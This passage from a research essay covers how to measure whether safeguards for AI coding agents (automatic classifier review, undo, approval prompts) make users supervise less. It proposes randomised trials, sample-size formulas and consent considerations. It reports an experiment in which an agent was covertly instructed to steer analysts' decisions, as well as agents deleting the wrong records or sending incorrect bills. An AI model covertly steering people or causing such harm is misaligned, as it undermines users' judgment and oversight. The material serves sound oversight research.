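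Grading the transcripts adds some uncertainty. Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can check afterwards whether an action matched what the user wanted, because even the user's feedback partly measures what they will tolerate. A model that grades transcripts has the same problem, and its errors could differ between the two modes. It would undercount harm in manual sessions if it sometimes treated an approval as a request. It might also undercount harm in auto mode if it resembled the classifier and so missed the mistakes the classifier had let through.

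Even perfect grades wouldn't be enough to calculate the offset. The 2.4% already includes the effect of any changes in how auto mode users behaved within a session, such as attempting riskier work, so it isn't the harm we would expect with unchanged behaviour. It also leaves out how many sessions they ran, so it doesn't measure their total harm.

### What to record

An offset can arise in any factor of the harm formula, so a study needs to measure each of them for the same users.

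| What to record | What it measures | An easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks per user | Exposure | Counting one long task as less work than three short ones |
| Danger of each task, rated in advance | Exposure | Rating a task after learning how it ended |
| Breadth of permissions | Exposure | Counting rules, when one broad rule can allow more than fifty narrow ones |
| Time spent checking | Supervision | Counting time away from the desk |
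| Interruptions per action | Supervision | Counting interruptions per turn when turns are getting longer |
| Total harm per user | The result | Counting only the harm that the safeguard covers |

Raters have to judge how dangerous a request is before they learn the outcome, because hindsight distorts their judgment. "Tidy up the old customer records" sounds routine, but it will seem more dangerous to a rater who knows that the agent deleted the wrong ones. Raters should therefore see the request and the agent's permissions, but nothing that happened later. They need to see the permissions because the same request is harmless in a test database and dangerous in a live one.

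Models can do this rating at scale. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model classified about 400,000 sessions by type of work and estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace. The researchers checked some of its labels against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions it had classed as creating or modifying code did show changed code. A risk rating would need a similar check, for example against how many incidents each class of task later produced among users without the safeguard.

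Checking time is much harder to measure. In a study of Anthropic's own staff, which Inc. Russia reported, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to answer. Counting all this waiting as checking would include time when the developer was away, such as at lunch. It would be better to record whether the developer opened the changed files, how much of them she viewed, and whether she ran any tests of her own.

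Even time actually spent reading may not show how well someone checked, because reading a plan for ten minutes won't reveal a command the plan leaves out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and who assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests. It presents these habits as practical shortcuts that can leave people with poor control.

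People's descriptions of their own checking are even less reliable. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study with planted attacks, 75.9% of users said they checked the AI's work. Yet in the medical task, which they rated the riskiest, they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks. Some of those attacks may have been hard for anyone to spot, but a survey alone would not have revealed how few were noticed.

Companies can already log some of the data they would need to detect an offset. Niemi reports in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* that Claude Code can export a record of each tool decision. The record shows whether the user approved the decision or the software approved it automatically, along with the result, the session and the user's identity. It leaves out prompts and the details of each action unless the company turns them on. A company that kept the default could count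 automatic approvals but couldn't tell whether the agent had listed a folder or deleted it. It also wouldn't know whether the user read the changes in a separate editor.

Data on harm outside the safeguard's coverage usually has to come from other sources, such as customer complaints, refunds and restored backups. For example, a study that counted only damaged records would miss the incorrect bills that the manager's agent sent to customers.

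### A silent safeguard and an announced one

Random assignment solves the problem that users choose their own protection. When the safeguard is automatic review, random assignment can also separate the engineering effect from the behavioural response, because a model can do the reviewing without the user knowing.

1. Researchers record a few weeks of each user's ordinary work.
2. They assign users at random to no automatic review, silent review or announced review. All three groups keep the same approval prompts.
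3. They tell the announced group what the reviewer does and what it misses. The other groups get a message of similar length about an unrelated feature.
4. They count total harm per user in each group for several months.

Users can't respond to protection they don't know about, so the difference between no review and silent review is the engineering effect. The silent and announced groups have the same protection, so any difference between them is the behavioural response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trial gives these results:

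| Group | Harm per 1,000 users a month |
|---|---|
| No automatic review | 50 |
| Silent review | 10 |
| Announced review | 18 |

The engineering effect is 40 and the response adds 8, so the offset is 20%. If the announcement instead made people more careful and harm in the announced group fell to 8, the offset would be −5%.

The prompts have to stay the same because users who lost them would check less even if they didn't trust the reviewer, and researchers would mistake that drop for risk compensation. Researchers can add a fourth group with announced review and no prompts to measure the effect of removing the prompts.

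Keeping the reviewer silent is difficult. Anthropic says about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto since mid-May had included a blocked action. If each session independently had a 10% chance of a block, about 65% of users would see at least one within ten sessions. Some would work out that something was checking the agent.

Researchers should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, including users in the silent group who discover the review when it blocks an action. People who delegate riskier work are blocked sooner, so dropping the users who find out would leave a more cautious group and make silent review look safer than it is. Keeping them means the trial will probably underestimate how much users respond to knowing about the review. Ending the trial early would let fewer users find out, but it would also leave them less time to discover riskier work they could hand over.

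Researchers have already run a randomised experiment inside Claude Code. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes how 50 analysts used it to evaluate a farm-advice programme. For each of four choices of method, the researchers randomly instructed the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, without telling the analysts. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Fifty people were enough to detect an effect this large, but the response to a safeguard could easily be much smaller.

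Researchers can also hide a spending cap from users until the agent reaches it. Users have to know about undo to use it, so researchers have to vary when users learn of it. They could save checkpoints for everyone from the start, tell a random half about undo immediately, and tell the rest two months later. They could then use the checkpoints to identify which of the uninformed users' losses during those two months could have been reversed with undo.

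Suppose the uninformed group suffers 30 units of harm, of which the checkpoints could have restored 18. If knowing about undo did not change users' behaviour, using it should reduce the harm to 12 units. If the informed group suffers 15, its change in behaviour has offset 3 of the 18 units, or 17%. This calculation assumes that users would have noticed every reversible loss in time. If they would have noticed only 15 of the 18 units in time, we would expect 15 units of harm with unchanged behaviour, and the estimated offset is zero. Researchers therefore need evidence about how quickly people notice damage, which they could get by watching the informed group use undo.

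Approval prompts are visible too, so researchers can randomly vary when users start to receive them and measure how total harm changes. This wouldn't isolate the engineering effect from user behavior, because a prompt prevents harm only if the user reads it and refuses the action.

People who work together will talk about a new feature, so if half a team learns about undo, the other half may know within a month. Researchers can prevent this by assigning everyone on a team to the same condition, but they then need more people because colleagues tend to work in similar ways.

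### The change of default in August 2026

A company that introduces a safeguard in stages creates something like an experiment. Anthropic did this when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The stages below come from its announcement and documentation.

| Users | What happened to new sessions |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, with no default of their own | Auto mode from 14 August, in recent versions of the program |
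| Enterprise plans, the Claude API and cloud platforms | Auto mode stayed optional at first; from version 2.1.283 it was the default |
| Organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Manual mode remained the default |
| Users who had already chosen another default | Their choice stayed in place, though many received a one-time offer to switch |

Researchers could compare how users who switched in August and users who were still waiting changed over the same weeks. If the share of tasks that touch live systems rose from 10% to 14% in the switched group and from 12% to 14% in the waiting group, the new default may have caused 2 points of the switched group's 4-point rise. The other 2 points might have come without it. The seat-belt researchers used the same method with state laws.

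The result would be more believable if the groups were changing at about the same rate before August, and if the waiting group's share rose in a similar way once it got the new default.

The comparison should include everyone whose default changed, even those who switched straight back to Manual mode, because comparing only the people who stayed in auto mode would bring back self-selection. If the default moved half of the eligible users into auto mode, an average change of 2 points would correspond to about 4 points among the people it moved. Those people accepted a default, so the result wouldn't necessarily apply to enthusiasts who had turned on auto mode in March.

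Several other things changed at about the same time. On 7 August, the day of the announcement, Anthropic stopped charging for the extra computing that the classifier needs on plans that were due to switch to the new default. Users on other plans still paid. The lower price might have led people to run more auto mode sessions. It took effect a week before the new default, so researchers could look for a separate change in that week. But one week is short, and users had already read the announcement.

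The comparison group also changed in July, when Claude Opus 4.8 became the default model on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and the Claude Platform on AWS, according to the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*. If the new model led these customers to delegate more, subtracting their growth from the switched group's growth would remove too much. Researchers could limit the comparison to sessions that used the same model throughout.

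Users were also taking on bigger jobs long before August. Anthropic estimated that the value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, or about 4% a month. Over the same period, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring or otherwise operating software grew from 14% to 21%. A comparison of July with September that ignored this trend would probably show riskier delegation even if the default had no effect.

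Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a fix in version 2.1.251 for an error that affected accounts whose new default was auto mode. Their first session after a fresh installation had started in Manual mode instead. Researchers should therefore record the mode in which each session started rather than infer it from the user's plan.

This design measures the combined effect of removing prompts, adding a classifier and showing users a notice about it. To estimate an offset, researchers would also have to predict how much harm would occur if users didn't change their behaviour. They could run the classifier on the actions that agents proposed in earlier manual sessions, including harmful ones that users refused, and count the harmful actions it would have allowed. The prediction would be approximate, because agents try something else when an action is blocked.

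Anthropic is the only organisation with records of everyone in this comparison, but a customer could run a smaller version. Garner Health used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. A company of that size could make it the default for a random half of its teams two months before the rest, at almost no extra cost.

### Planted test actions

Researchers running a field study may have to wait months for a serious incident. In a test environment, they can create a dangerous situation themselves, as Anthropic did when it showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command. That study measured the testers' attention but didn't vary what they believed about their protection. A study of risk compensation could vary those beliefs as follows.

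1. Researchers set up copies of realistic projects, with invented data and no way to send anything outside.
2. They tell a random half of the participants that a reviewing model will check every action after them, and turn the reviewer on for that half.
3. They tell the other half that nobody will check the actions they approve, and turn the reviewer off.
4. Partway through, they replace the text of one harmless prompt with a dangerous command, and record whether the participant refuses it.
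5. At the end, they ask what protection each participant thought there was.

Both messages are true, and the difference between the reviewers doesn't matter because the dangerous command never runs. If the reviewers who expect a backstop refuse fewer dangerous commands, their belief has made them less careful. Habituation can't explain the difference as long as both groups have seen the same number of prompts.

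The question at the end checks whether the messages worked. People often assume that nothing in a test can do lasting damage, so some participants in the unprotected half will believe in a backstop anyway. Suppose 90% of the protected half and 50% of the unprotected half believe in one, and the refusal rates differ by 4 points. The message changed the beliefs of about 40 people in every 100. If it affected only those people, their refusal rate would have changed by about 10 points. Comparing believers with non-believers would be less reliable, because trusting people may also be careless for other reasons.

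Planted commands show how closely people supervise an agent but not how much they choose to delegate to it. To measure delegation, researchers could offer each participant 20 tasks with different risks and let her decide which to give to the agent. A bonus for every finished task and a deduction for every harmful action would give her something to lose. But a small deduction is very different from having to explain to customers why their records are gone, so the test would be better at detecting a response than at predicting its size at work.

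### How many tasks a trial needs

Serious harm is rare, which makes an offset expensive to detect by counting incidents. Suppose an agent without a safeguard causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the safeguard should halve that. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group then needs about this many tasks:

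*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a drop in the harm rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 would require about 47,000 tasks per group. Researchers would expect around 47 harms without the safeguard and 24 with it.

Suppose users respond to the safeguard and the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 tasks. This cancels 0.1 of the 0.5 reduction, so the offset is 20% if users delegate the same number of tasks. To tell 0.5 from 0.6, researchers need about 860,000 tasks per group, 18 times as many, because the difference between the rates is one-fifth as large and the formula divides by its square. If the harm were ten times rarer, each group would need roughly ten times as many tasks.

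A trial of that size, with 860,000 tasks in each of the three groups, would still measure the offset only roughly. An estimate of 20% would have an uncertainty range of about 7% to 33%.

These figures assume that all tasks are independent, but one user's tasks resemble each other. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks per user and *ρ* measures how similar a user's tasks are, from 0 to 1. If each user contributes 200 tasks and *ρ* is only 0.01, the required sample triples to about 2.6 million tasks per group.

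The trial also has to measure total harm per user, because harm per task doesn't capture any increase in how many tasks users delegate. If the users who cause 0.6 harms per 1,000 tasks also delegate 20% more tasks, the offset is 44% rather than 20%.

Measuring the behaviour directly takes far less data. Suppose users without a safeguard open 50% of the agent's finished changes and researchers want to detect a fall to 45%. The formula gives about 1,600 changes per group if the changes are independent. Changes from the same user won't be, because some developers consistently give agents more autonomy than others, as Wu and colleagues found in their survey. If each user contributes 20 changes and *ρ* is 0.3, each group needs about 10,500 changes, from around 520 people. A large company could collect that much data within weeks.

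Researchers can then turn the behaviour into an estimated offset. If a safeguard stops a share *e* of the harm that reaches it, and users' responses multiply the incoming harm by *g*:

Offset = (*g* − 1) × (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

For example, if users delegate 10% more tasks, each task is 10% more dangerous, and users miss 5% more of the harmful actions, *g* is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.05, or about 1.27. The offset is 27% for a safeguard that stops half of the harm and about 7% for one that stops 80%.

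This shortcut works only if the safeguard handles the new tasks as well as the old ones. It would have failed for the manager with the bills, whose extra harm came entirely from work that undo didn't cover. Researchers need to estimate *e* separately for each kind of task. They still have to count incidents to check whether the tasks they rated as twice as dangerous cause twice as much harm.

### Delegation traces

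A single task can contain several changes in behaviour. A user might hand over most of a job, check one part closely and take it back when she finds a mistake. In October 2026, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, proposed recording this whole sequence as an "enacted delegation trace". Each trace has three parts:

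- the scope of what the user hands over, and how central it is to the final result;
- the oversight she carries out afterwards, such as inspecting evidence or revising the AI's work;
- the recovery of control, meaning whether she notices a problem, stops or reverses the AI's work and takes over.

Scope corresponds to exposure, while oversight and recovery cover supervision and its consequences. For the developer with the payments module, the scope is the whole module plus permission to edit it. The trace shows no oversight until she returns from lunch, and recovery begins when she reads the result and rewinds. Another developer might hand over the same module but stop the agent within a minute of it going wrong. A log that recorded only that both had let the agent edit without asking would not distinguish them. Chiatti and colleagues point out that broad delegation with timely recovery may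 be better oversight than narrow delegation that nobody inspects.

The proposal is based on a study of what people said they would do. 56 participants from a technical university in Milan each judged seven AI answers to questions about videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and said whether, for a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully. They chose verification in 59% of cases and full delegation in 12%. Even when their trust was high, they chose to keep some control 79% of the time, so a trust questionnaire would be a poor substitute for recording what people delegate.

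Chiatti and colleagues found that, after adjusting for trust, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by a factor of 1.22 with each successive task, or about 3.3 from the first task to the seventh. The participants received no new safeguard, so anyone who introduced one halfway through a study without a comparison group could mistake this drift for risk compensation. The estimate is uncertain, and the researchers can't tell whether learning, growing comfort or fatigue caused the increase.

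Nobody has yet implemented or validated delegation traces. The first planned study would have students answer questions about recorded lessons with an AI's help, under different time limits and with points at stake. It would vary how the assistant presents its answers and how often it is wrong, but not whether a safeguard protects the student. To estimate an offset, researchers would have to randomly assign the safeguard and add up the harm in each trace, including harm that appears after the session ends.

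### Consent and people outside the trial

A trial that withholds a safeguard from some users exposes them to harm the safeguard might have prevented. Withholding it is easiest to defend while it is new and scarce, or when nobody knows whether it helps. Once good evidence shows that it does, researchers can give it to everyone and vary only when users receive it or what they are told about it. They should also decide in advance how large a difference in serious harm between groups would end the trial early.

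Silent review conceals something from users but doesn't take away any protection they think they have. Telling them about a safeguard that doesn't exist would leave them without protection they expect, and they might hand over work they would otherwise have kept. This deception would isolate the behavioural response well, but if researchers use it at all, they should use harmless planted commands and explain the deception afterwards. The hidden instructions in Anthropic's experiment with analysts were less troubling because the farm programme was fictional, so nobody lost a service through a bad recommendation. Chiatti and colleagues likewise want any rewards and penalties in their study to keep the interaction low-risk.

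Users' consent doesn't cover the customers who receive an agent's emails or the colleagues who share its database. A trial with real users should therefore measure harm to these people without adding to it, for instance by requiring approval in every trial group before any message leaves the company. That rule would also hide any offset that occurs through those messages, so researchers would have to study that kind of offset in a test environment.

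Measuring supervision also requires monitoring employees. The logs Niemi describes can include each user's email address, so an employer could use them to discipline people who don't read the agent's changes. Employees who fear this will open every file whether or not they read it. An outside research group that replaced names with codes and gave the employer only group averages would protect employees better and would probably get more accurate data.
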